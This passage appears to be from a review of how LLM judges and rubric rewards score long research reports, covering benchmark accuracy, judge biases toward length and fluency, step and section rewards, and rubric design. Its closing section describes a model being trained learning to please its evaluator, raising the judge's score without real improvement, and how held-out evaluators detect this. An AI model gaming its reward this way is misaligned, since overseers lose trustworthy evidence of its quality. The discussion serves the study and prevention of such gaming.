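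Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judges with human experts on long texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,966 outputs from six datasets, with an average length of about 9,250 tokens. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs that it puts in the same order as the experts did. (In one dataset, it only decides whether a final answer is correct.)

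The test covered eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without reasoning. Each judge was tested in four setups: the task alone, the task with a rubric, the task with reference material such as an expert's report, and the task with both. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4% accuracy, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. The table gives the eight judges' average accuracy on five of the datasets, in percent.

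| Dataset | Task alone | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a final answer | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 |
| Research reports, plain text | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Research reports with tables and figures | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 57.8 | – |
| Medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 |

Accuracy can fall below 50% even if the judges did no worse than a coin toss, because a judge that gives two reports the same score gets the pair wrong unless the experts tied them too. Chen and colleagues also count an error when a text is too long for the judge or a safety filter stops it from answering.

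The experts did not fully agree with one another either. Their agreement on the plain-text reports was 68.4%, so a judge with a rubric matches their average score about as well as they match each other, although the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. On the reports with tables and figures, the annotators' average scores had a reliability of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and the judges fell well short.

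Length explains only part of the difficulty. Accuracy tended to fall with length in three datasets, but not for plain-text reports, creative writing or medical reviews. Judges also struggle even when answers are only a few paragraphs long. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 automatic methods by having them compare two answers to the same question, using an expert-checked reference. The best method, OpenAI's o1-mini, was right 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.9% for people with doctorates and 47.7% for a rule based on length alone.

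Perfect agreement with the experts in LongJudgeBench would not show that a judge catches false prices, because neither scale the experts used has a separate criterion for factual accuracy. The experts scored the plain-text reports for coverage, insight, readability and instruction following, and the other reports for structure, presentation and bias.

### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A developer could replace the prompted judge with a reward model trained on people's preferences. Two benchmarks that compare these kinds of evaluator give conflicting results about which is better.

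Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, cover question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The evaluator picks the best of four responses, or the better of two in mathematics. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, use only research reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. Their 331 items each contain two, three or four reports on one question. The evaluator picks the best and, in the larger sets, also has to rank them all. Four evaluators near the top of the first benchmark also appear in the second:

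| Evaluator | Type | Long-form RewardBench | DeepResearch RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-RM, 70B | Classifier | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 73.6 | 78.9 |

The 74.9 and 78.9 are the best results on their benchmarks. On Long-form RewardBench, classifiers scored highest for writing (83.1, compared with 79.4 for the best prompted judge) and for answers based on documents (77.5, compared with 71.9). Prompted judges did better in mathematics, where Gemini reached 90.2 and the best classifier 78.7. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the prompted judges' ability to reason before they answer. On research reports, prompted judges took the top seven places.

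The reversal may be partly due to how each benchmark chose its texts. In Long-form RewardBench, the preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, so an evaluator that favours longer responses scores better. Liu and colleagues aimed to group only reports whose lengths differ by at most 10%, which removes that advantage.

The labels may also favour some judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the research reports with rubrics before people with doctoral training checked the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that finished first, is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people agreed on only 63% of the rankings before they discussed them.

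### A local error hardly moves the score

If a judge's overall score behaves like an average over the bus report's forty paragraphs, one false price barely lowers it, just as one wrong step barely lowers the mean score of a long chain of reasoning. If the judge scores in whole numbers, the drop probably won't show. The error can't affect the score at all unless the judge detects it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether evaluators notice a false or harmful statement in a long response. They made two versions of responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, one with such a statement and the other with a correct or harmless statement in the same place. GPT-4o preferred the sound version less reliably as the responses got longer, and also when the error was in the middle. A Skywork classifier was less affected by length, but it recognised errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones.

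When a report leaves out something important, there is no false sentence to notice. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, introduces ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the system had retrieved. The audit measures four things:

- invented claims
- claims attributed to the wrong source
- the quality of the citations
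- how many of the necessary facts the report includes

Wu found that strong research systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay stable.

The same paper proposes ClaimWriter, a replacement for the part of the system that writes the report. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline and drafts each section from claims that keep a link to their source. In three existing systems, changing only the writer cut invented claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised the share of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. The links also help with updates. When a source changed, ClaimWriter carried the new facts into the revised report more often than other updating methods.

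Overall report quality stayed largely the same. If a developer had used that measure as the reward, a large gain in accuracy would have barely raised the model's reward.

### Fluent structure passes for an answer

One LongJudgeBench question is about how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecular orientation is uncertain. The hard part is choosing the field's direction. One report of about 12,000 tokens mostly covered Gaussian's field commands, another program called VASP and other general topics, and included only a few sentences on the direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and people gave it 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-Max wrongly treated broad coverage as a real answer.

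If length and organisation earned those extra points, a short report that solves the direction problem could score lower than this one.

Precise numbers can have the same effect as good organisation. In a case from Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references to one with 40. The winning report contained figures such as a 60.82% reduction in power use, and the judge praised this precision while remarking that the citations might not be real. In another case, DeepSeek-V3 chose a report for its diagrams, code samples and headings over one a quarter as long that cited the official specification. (The benchmark's length filter should have excluded such an unequal pair.)

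According to *ReportLogic* (2026), many evaluation methods largely overlook whether a report explicitly supports its claims or merely reads well.

### The judge has not seen the sources

A judge that sees only the bus report cannot detect that the manufacturer's price list gives a different figure. It can flag an implausible price, but it cannot distinguish a plausible wrong price from a correct one.

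Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how a judge's assessments changed when they varied only what it could see. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answers that its sources don't allow an estimate. The judge read this answer three times and found no error. When it could also read the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

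On one set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items they flagged and the share of sound items they passed, so 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did worse than the cheapest judge did with it.

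With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they had found with the full text. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 percentage points. To catch the false bus price, a judge would probably need only the right line of the price list.

Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a correct reference summary along with the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A bus report can also be written in many acceptable ways. A plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

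A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. *GroundedGEO* (2026), an audit of rankings in AI search, found that a judge given the evidence still accepted many unsupported claims.

A judge also needs to know what the developer wants. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input did, but it did not help the judge find more errors. Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which a judge chose the wrong report, and in 33 of them the judge had relied on criteria outside the rubric.

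One question in their benchmark compares improving small models through reinforcement learning with improving them through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Points explaining why distillation works better carried a third of the rubric's weight. All three judges preferred a report that missed every one of these points, apparently because it had newer sources and more benchmark results. The judges did not see the rubric, so this kind of error is partly due to a lack of information.

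Feedback from an uninformed judge can make a text worse. In a test of instruction following by Kumar and colleagues, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. The share fell to 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Revising without any feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%, and revising with a correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. Hiding the entire task from a judge is unusual, but feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints lowered the share nearly as much.

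These measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them, which Kumar and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of control systems. They wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the target.

### The judge does not know the subject

Another question in LongJudgeBench asks how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method for sending data that Anthropic had recently released. One report of about 14,000 tokens mainly described a different kind of streaming, the one in Anthropic's Messages API. The judge, Qwen3-Max, did not distinguish the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Because the report was still about streaming, catching the error required knowledge of the subject.

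Missing knowledge can also make a judge reject something true. Liu and colleagues describe two reports that both gave the correct box-office takings of the Chinese film *Nezha 2*, 154.46 yi yuan (about $2.1 billion, as a yi is 100 million). Qwen3-235B read yi as billion, arrived at $21.5 billion and marked the figure as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected it. The judges penalised only one of the reports, although both contained the same number.

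Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), who built the DEER benchmark for expert-level reports, warn that judges may miss errors that take expertise to recognise. Results on the medical reviews in LongJudgeBench are consistent with this. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared the reviews for insight, and the judges matched their preferences only about half the time. Reference material did not help, so access to more text may not replace knowing what matters in a field. But insight is partly a matter of taste, so this is weaker evidence than the two factual mistakes.

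Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that even PhD-level specialists were right only 60.8% of the time when they checked claims from research reports without assistance. Human scores for long reports may therefore contain many of the errors that developers hope a judge will avoid.

### The scores bunch together

Liu and colleagues found that judges who score research reports one at a time tend to stay within a narrow range and most often give 80 or 85. Suppose four bus reports deserve 78, 82, 84 and 87, and the judge rounds to the nearest five. It gives 80, 80, 85 and 85, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rounding preserves a difference between the 82 and the 84, the smallest of the three gaps, and erases the other two. If the reports deserve 83, 84, 86 and 87, all four get 85, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

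Ties also seem to explain much of what a rubric adds in LongJudgeBench. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that makes some allowance for ties. Without any ties,

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + τ) ÷ 2

On the plain-text reports, a rubric raised Qwen3-Max's τ from 0.306 to 0.363. By the formula, accuracy should have risen from 65% to 68%, but it rose from 55% to 71%. The rubric seems to have broken many ties while improving the judge's ordering only a little, perhaps because a total over several criteria can take more values than one overall score.

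Asking the judge to compare reports directly avoids tied scores. On research reports, direct comparison was 25 to 28 percentage points more accurate than scoring each report separately. On Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4.1 was 74.6% accurate when it picked the best response and 53.1% when it scored each one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 73.6% and 40.8%. Huang and colleagues count a tie for first place as a failure, so these gaps don't measure how often the judge preferred a worse response.

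When a judge compares reports, their order can also affect its verdict. On DeepResearch RewardBench, changing the order shifted accuracy by up to 7 points. In LongJudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini reversed its preference in 78.7% of creative-writing pairs when the two texts swapped places, while Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10.6%. On medical reviews, the reversal rate ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

Judges that compare answers also rarely rate two as equally good. In *LFQA-E*, GPT-4o identified only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese, and no other model that Fan and colleagues list did better. If four bus reports are equally good, a forced ranking trains the model on differences that do not exist.

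### Where one judge works, and what similar judges would add

A single judge does well when it has something definite to check against. With a reference answer, the judges in LongJudgeBench averaged 81.7% at deciding whether a long analysis had reached the right result, and the best reached 89.2%. A single judge can also do well when choosing between two reports. GPT-4.1 picked the better one 91.9% of the time on DeepResearch RewardBench, though it had helped score some of the candidates at an early stage. With three reports, it was right 60.1% of the time.

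One judge may also be good enough to rank research systems, because a ranking averages over many reports. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two judges look for flaws in reports by several agents. Their results for conclusions that went beyond the evidence correlated at 0.91 across agents. But on individual questions, their agreement on flaws never exceeded 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training depends on scores for individual reports, so a judge that ranks systems well may still provide a poor reward.

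Adding judges of the same kind would help little with most of the five causes:

| Cause | Effect of adding similar judges |
|---|---|
| Local errors | One judge may notice what the others miss, but averaging dilutes its low mark |
| Fluent structure | None if they all prefer it |
| Missing sources | None |
| Missing subject knowledge | None where they have the same gaps |
| Bunched scores | The average can take more values, but the new differences may be noise |

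A panel of models from different developers could do somewhat better, although their errors are also correlated. Liu and colleagues used a model to classify all the wrong choices made by three judges. More than 80% of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3-235B, and about 80% of the errors caused by length or structure came from DeepSeek-V3. The other two judges could often outvote these mistakes. But about 62% of all errors came from using criteria outside the rubric, and all three judges did this at roughly the same rate, so voting would not remove these errors. A majority vote would also have failed on *Nezha 2*, where two of the three judges rejected the correct figure.

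## How can a report be scored part by part?

If the false price in paragraph 6 of the bus report hardly moves an overall mark, the obvious remedy is to score paragraph 6 by itself. But a paragraph is only one way to cut up a report. A developer can score any of these parts:

| Part | Example from the bus report | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | An outline with sections on costs, winter range and depots | Whether it covers the question in a sensible order |
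| Search | A query for the manufacturer's price list | Whether it finds useful documents |
| Paragraph | The account of winter range | Whether it is relevant, detailed and sourced |
| Claim | "The electric model costs 40% more" | Whether the cited source supports it |
| Criterion | "Compares running costs" | Whether the report meets it |

Scoring an agent's plans and searches requires a record of its work, because they do not appear in the finished report. Using many criteria breaks the judgement into parts without dividing the text, so the total of their scores is still one reward for the entire report.

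### Rewards for single sentences

The idea is older than research agents. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark the errors in a model's answers to factual questions. The reference answers averaged about 65 words, which counted as long at the time. They trained three reward models on these marks:

- one scores each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence
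- one scores each sentence for false or unverifiable statements
- one scores the whole answer for missing information

Training multiplies each score by a weight for its reward model and applies the result at the last token of the scored segment. In one example, a model answers a question about boiling water in two sentences. The first sentence earns +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second earns +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer earns +0.3 for completeness. An ordinary preference reward would be a single number at the end, which wouldn't show which sentence was at fault.

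People agreed more often on these marks than on which of two answers was better, and each task took about six minutes per question. The model trained on the three rewards made fewer errors of every kind than one trained on preferences.

Their experiment on toxic language is a cleaner test of whether the position of a reward matters. GPT-2 wrote continuations of at most 48 tokens for prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. In one training version, an automatic toxicity detector scored the whole continuation. In the other, the reward for each sentence was the change in toxicity it caused. These changes add up to the whole-text reward plus a constant, just as advantages add up along a chain, so both versions rewarded the same outcome. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

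### A reward for each action, then one for the report

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Report*, applied step rewards to full research reports. Their agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, drafts a short outline, then searches for material and writes each section. It rereads the draft and either splits a section into subsections or stops. The agent first learns to imitate a larger model, the teacher. Reinforcement learning then trains it on single actions, and each kind of action has its own criteria:

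| Action | Checked by code | Scored by a judge or against a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 to 7 sections, in the user's language | Guidance for the writer, clear hierarchy and logical order, each from 1 to 5; reliable content |
| Search | – | Share of the reference documents found |
| Write | 100 to 2,000 tokens, at most 12 citations, in the user's language | Relevance, coverage, depth and novelty, each from 1 to 5; claims that agree with their citations; overlap with the reference citations, or zero if any citation is invented |
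| Stop | – | 1 if the decision matches the reference, otherwise 0 |

The references come from the teacher's own runs. The teacher was bad at stopping at the right point, so the developers made it expand each report up to twelve times and treated the highest-scoring draft as the right stopping point. An agent that finds good documents the teacher missed gets no credit for them at this stage.

The last stage uses no action rewards. A judge scores only the finished report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and the agent can act differently from the teacher. The table shows the scores Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after each stage on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks.

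| Training so far | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instructions | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.73 | 46.24 | 48.10 | 47.61 | 41.79 |
| With action rewards | 48.81 | 48.70 | 51.36 | 48.64 | 42.25 |
| With whole-report reward | 50.11 | 50.54 | 52.64 | 48.87 | 44.17 |

The two kinds of reward seem to improve different qualities. Action rewards raised insight by 3.3 points and readability by only 0.5, while the whole-report reward raised insight by 1.3 and readability by 1.9. The difference in readability makes sense if readability depends on how paragraphs fit together, which a score for one paragraph cannot measure. On a second benchmark of business questions, the average score barely changed with action rewards (from 6.04 to 6.06), then rose to 6.60 with the whole-report reward.

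*AgentCPM-Report* adds the stages in a fixed order and never tests the effect of removing an individual reward. Its results therefore don't show which of the plan, search, writing and stopping rewards helped most, or how well the whole-report reward would have worked alone. The removal tests cover other parts of the system. Imitating the teacher's full runs, instead of cutting them at the best draft, lowered the imitation score from 46.73 to 45.80. With a larger, untrained model, fixing the outline in advance lowered the score from 50.72 to 49.90.

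Some of the improvement may also come from writing more. The number of writing actions per report rose from 21 after imitation to 37 with action rewards and 40 at the end. When the developers forced the final agent to expand its outline a set number of times, deep reports scored nearly 6 points higher than shallow ones on comprehensiveness and insight, with gains levelling off at about nine expansions. The extra sections may well contain useful material, but judges also tend to favour longer reports.

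### Only the criteria that apply

A search query can't be well argued, and a conclusion can't find documents. If a judge scores every step on every criterion, many of the scores will be meaningless. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, avoid this with fixed rules for an agent that looks up evidence to answer medical questions:

- The opening step must put the clinical question clearly.
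- A search must look for relevant evidence.
- Any step that follows a successful search must assess the evidence and apply it to the patient.
- The answering step must review the reasoning and the decision.

A step can fall under several criteria at once. Clinicians helped write the original 26 criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer. An automatic procedure then merged criteria that nearly always agreed, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that almost every step passed or almost every step failed, leaving 15.

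FaithMed compares each step's score with the scores of steps from other attempts that had seen similar evidence, and adds the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.05. A step two standard deviations below its comparison group therefore loses only 0.1, while a correct answer gets an outcome advantage of +1 when half the attempts in its group are correct. The step scores can hardly override the outcome, but they are the only signal left when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

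The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests for models that had not first learned from worked examples.

| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answer and one process score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct answer and a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The same criteria barely helped when they were used to give one score for the whole attempt. Zhang and colleagues say this is because early searches got credit or blame for how later steps handled the evidence. For the two models that had first learned from worked examples, the advantage of step scores over scoring only the answer shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points, and the whole-attempt score made both models slightly worse.

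They also removed one group of criteria at a time from the small model's training. Without the search criteria, the model's search score fell by 8.3 points and its score for assessing evidence fell by 5.9, presumably because it had worse evidence to assess. Removing the criteria for the opening question lowered that step's score by 3.2 points and the final review's score by 4.8. So rewarding one part can improve or worsen another. All of these tests have known answers, which keep the step scores tied to success, but a report has nothing comparable.

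### Three sections and three evaluators

Suppose the bus report has three sections, and three evaluators score each section. The evidence evaluator opens the cited sources, the reasoning evaluator checks whether the conclusions follow, and the coverage evaluator looks for missing points. The evidence score has a weight of 0.4, and the other two scores have 0.3 each. The false price is in the costs section of report A.

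| Section of report A | Evidence | Reasoning | Coverage | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Winter range | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Depots | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |

Report B is duller but has no serious fault, and every evaluator gives each of its sections 0.75.

| Rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three section averages | 0.79 | 0.75 |
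| Lowest section average | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Lowest of the nine scores | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The overall average puts A first and doesn't show that one of its sections failed. Both minimum rules put B first. If 0.5 is a pass, only the minimum over all nine scores fails A's costs section. The other minimum rule passes it at 0.62, because good reasoning and coverage make up for bad evidence.

Taking the minimum is also the rule most vulnerable to false alarms, because a single one among the nine checks fails the whole report. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 37% of sound reports would fail. Scoring a section again before failing it would help if the error is random.

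In training, the choice affects which sections are rewarded. Suppose GRPO compares only these two reports. Using the overall average as the reward gives every section of A an advantage of +1, including the one with the false price, while using the minimum gives every section −1, including the two good ones. Comparing the reports section by section gives A −1 for costs and +1 for winter range and depots, which is what the developer wants. But this works only if the reports have matching sections, and two reports on the same question may be organised differently. FaithMed solves the same problem for steps by grouping those that follow similar evidence.

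A worse problem is that deleting the costs section from report A raises its score under every rule in the table. The average rises from 0.79 to 0.87 and the lowest score from 0.20 to 0.80, even though the report is about whether to buy buses and no longer covers what they cost.

### Scoring what is missing

An evaluator of clinical notes deals with this by making completeness a step. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM to check notes that a language model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. They scored the part of the note that lists each medical problem with an assessment and a plan, and physicians helped define its steps:

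1. The name or description of each problem is a step.
2. Each sentence under a problem is a step.
3. After each problem comes a step for whether anything about that problem is missing.
4. After the last problem comes a step for whether the note leaves anything out.
5. A final step scores the note as a whole.

In one example, a note on a neck strain leaves out the MRI scan that the doctor ordered. The omission doesn't make any sentence wrong, but the completeness step for the neck strain scores 0.11. A sentence that tells the patient to return in a month, when the doctor said a week, scores 0.007. The bus report could have similar steps, one after each section and one at the end. Deleting the costs section would lower the score at the final step.

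Wang and colleagues created training data by deliberately damaging good notes. They replaced sound sentences at random with inaccurate, invented or unhelpful ones written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and removed other steps or whole problems. This provides a label for every step without anyone annotating real errors.

The PRM multiplies its step scores and picks the note with the highest product. On notes from a different model, it picked the undamaged version in 98.8% of 80 cases, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro as a prompted judge. The researchers had damaged these notes in the same way as the training notes, so real errors may be harder to find. Choosing which of three notes physicians preferred was much harder, and a note can be free of errors without being the one a physician would choose. The PRM picked the preferred note in 45 of 80 cases (56.2%), compared with 41 (51.2%) when it used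 only its final score and 40 (50.0%) for Gemini. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

### Turning criteria into a reward

Most systems for training research agents still give one reward per report, but compute it from many criteria. They differ in how they grade each criterion, where the criteria come from, and whether they compare reports with each other.

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, first scored its research agent's reports on each criterion as 1 if fully met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), judges agreed less with each other and with human experts about "partly" than about the other grades, so StepFun dropped the middle grade. A report that partly meets a desirable criterion now gets 0 for it, and a report that partly commits a fault is scored as committing it.

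Suppose the bus report partly compares running costs (weight 3), fully covers winter range (weight 2) and partly commits the fault of giving prices without sources (weight −2). With three grades it scores 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5. With two grades it scores 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. The stricter rule removes an unreliable grade, but it also removes the reward for partly meeting a criterion. If every attempt in a group only partly compares running costs, they all get the same score on that criterion. The finished agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, but that score reflects its whole training programme, not just the change of grades.

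*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the intermediate grades, scoring each criterion from 0 to 4, and focuses on where the criteria come from. It starts from documents, whereas usually a model reads a question and guesses what a good answer should contain. A model splits a broad topic into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each, repeating this up to three levels deep to build an evidence tree. The questions at the ends of the branches become the criteria, about seven per report. The model writes the research question last, so that the question asks for what the criteria will check.

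Zhu and colleagues tested the criteria on 750 reports. They replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors and checked whether the original scored higher than the altered copy. It did in 93.9% of cases with criteria from the evidence tree and in 86.8% with criteria that a model wrote from the question and search results. A single false price would be harder to catch, since it lowers the score only if a criterion concerns that price.

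Even when a criterion depends on a single fact, such as a price, getting that fact wrong has only a small effect on the reward. The criteria make up 0.5 of DeepRubric's training reward, and the rest comes from format (0.2), citations (0.2) and use of search (0.1). If the price decides one of seven equally weighted criteria, getting it completely wrong lowers the reward by 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.07. The citation score may also fall if the cited page gives the correct price.

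Criteria can also come from people's preferences. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts for each pair. They used GRPO to train a model to write weighted criteria for a given question. A set of criteria gets a reward of +1 if it gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. The reward also includes a judge's score for the quality of the criteria and a penalty of 1 if the format is wrong.

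On held-out pairs of reports, the learned criteria matched the majority preference of three experts 65.7% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. The real limit is probably higher, because a majority is easier to predict than one person's vote. One fixed set of general criteria matched the majority only 48.8% of the time, so detailed scoring doesn't help if it uses the wrong criteria.

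*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reports with each other instead of giving them absolute scores. For each question, the agent writes eight reports. The judge compares them in random groups of two or four, using the criteria, and picks the best one or two in each group. Winners get a point and go on to the next round. After several tournaments, the reports' points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, become the reward.

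Like any forced ranking, this creates differences between equally good reports. If four such reports are compared in one knockout tournament, the winner gets 2 points, the runner-up 1 and the others none, which are rescaled to rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Repeating the tournament reduces the effect of luck, but rescaling enlarges any remaining difference. The reward also ranks whole reports, so it can't show which paragraph made a report lose.

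### How much better than one overall score?

The researchers mostly compared these methods with other kinds of criteria, and tested only two of them against a single overall score.

| Method | Compared with | Measure | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned criteria | One overall score by the same base model | Agreement with experts | 54.0% | 65.7% |
| Learned criteria | One overall score by GPT-5 | Agreement with experts | 60.3% | 65.7% |
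| Learned criteria | General criteria as training reward | DeepResearch Bench | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| Evidence tree | Criteria written from the question alone | Average of three benchmarks | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Tournaments | One overall score as training reward | DeepResearch Bench | 32.1 | 55.1 |
| Tournaments | Criteria normalised separately as training reward | DeepResearch Bench | 50.7 | 55.1 |

The learned criteria beat the same base model's overall score by 11.7 points, but this lead may overstate how much the criteria help. During training, a much larger Qwen model scored the reports against the criteria. If it also did so in the test, some of the lead comes from using a better judge. The lead over GPT-5's overall score is 5.4 points.

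The tournament experiment is the only one that trained an agent on a single overall score. That agent improved from 32.1 to 38.6 in its first pass through the data, then fell back to 32.1 in the second, so the 23-point gap reflects this collapse as much as the merit of tournaments. Adding up scores for separate criteria gave 41.2. Normalising each criterion within the group before adding, so that one with a narrow range still counts, gave 50.7, which is most of the improvement without a tournament.

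The 55.1 is also the best result from ten tournament designs compared on the test itself. The lowest scored 46.0 and the average was 51.8, about one point above the score for separately normalised criteria. The same Qwen model also judged the tournaments and graded the test, so an agent that had learned what that model scores highly would do well. These results are good evidence against training on one overall score, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

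### Good paragraphs and poor reports

Suppose paragraph 6 of the bus report gives the manufacturer's list price and paragraph 31 gives a different price from a newspaper, each with a correct citation. An evidence evaluator that sees one paragraph at a time gives both full marks, although the report contradicts itself. Scoring paragraphs separately can also miss repetition. The paragraph criteria in *AgentCPM-Report* reward coverage and depth but include no check against the other sections, so forty paragraphs could each earn marks for restating the main facts. However, the agent's instructions tell it to avoid repetition, and the whole-report reward in the last stage can penalise it.

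One solution is to show the evaluator the entire report and ask about one part, as Wu and colleagues did with their short answers. If a 10,000-token report has forty paragraphs, each evaluator must read 400,000 tokens to score them separately. Asking for all forty scores in one call uses fewer tokens, but may make the evaluator less careful. To find contradictions, it may be enough to extract the claims and compare those about the same thing, instead of comparing all 780 pairs of paragraphs.

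Judging takes enough computation that it already affects how developers train these agents. Scoring a report on all its criteria took StepFun dozens of calls to a large model, so it trained a smaller judge. Lv and colleagues trained their agents on 32 processors and used another 192 to run the judge. In the tournament experiment, training took 11 hours with separate scores and 68 hours with three tournaments per question. The number of calls per question rose only from 8 to 21, but each tournament call included at least two reports, and later rounds had to wait for earlier ones.

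Scoring parts can also save time if the agent doesn't have to write a whole report to get a score. *AgentCPM-Report* trained the agent on single actions starting from saved drafts, so it wrote one paragraph or one plan at a time. An update took about 14 minutes, compared with nearly two hours in the whole-report stage.

### Questions with verifiers

Another approach is to choose research questions that come with a way of checking the result. The first version of DR Tulu, a 2025 agent, was trained on long-form questions with criteria that changed during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes how these criteria were updated with new information from the agent's searches and from differences between its answers. DeepRubric, which used criteria fixed in advance, matched DR Tulu's average on three benchmarks (68.3 against 68.2) with about a thirteenth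 of the processor time, though the two used different search tools in training.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues prepare more of the task beforehand. A research agent explores a collection of documents and uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier for it. The verifier can check for facts that the agent being trained hasn't been shown and has to find for itself. The team also saved the web pages that the agent being trained was likely to need, which cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8.

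The resulting 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. Chen and colleagues trained it on web search, company filings and scientific literature by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's examples. The average measures accuracy, so it doesn't measure whether the model writes more coherent reports than one trained on paragraphs.

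For the bus report, a verified question might ask for a certain model's list price or its range at −10°C, and an agent that gave the false price would fail. Whether the city should buy the buses also depends on how it weighs cost against clean air, and no document in the collection can settle that.

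## How can one tell that a model is learning to please its evaluator?

If the rubric score of the bus reports climbs from 50 to 80 during training, the reports may be better, or the model may have learned what the judge accepts. As *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out, the score from the training rubric can't show which happened, because training is bound to raise it.

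The usual test is to train against one evaluator, save outputs at regular intervals, and have other evaluators not used in training grade the same outputs. If all the scores rise, the model is probably improving. If the training evaluator's scores keep rising while the other evaluators' scores level off or fall, the model is probably learning to please its evaluator.

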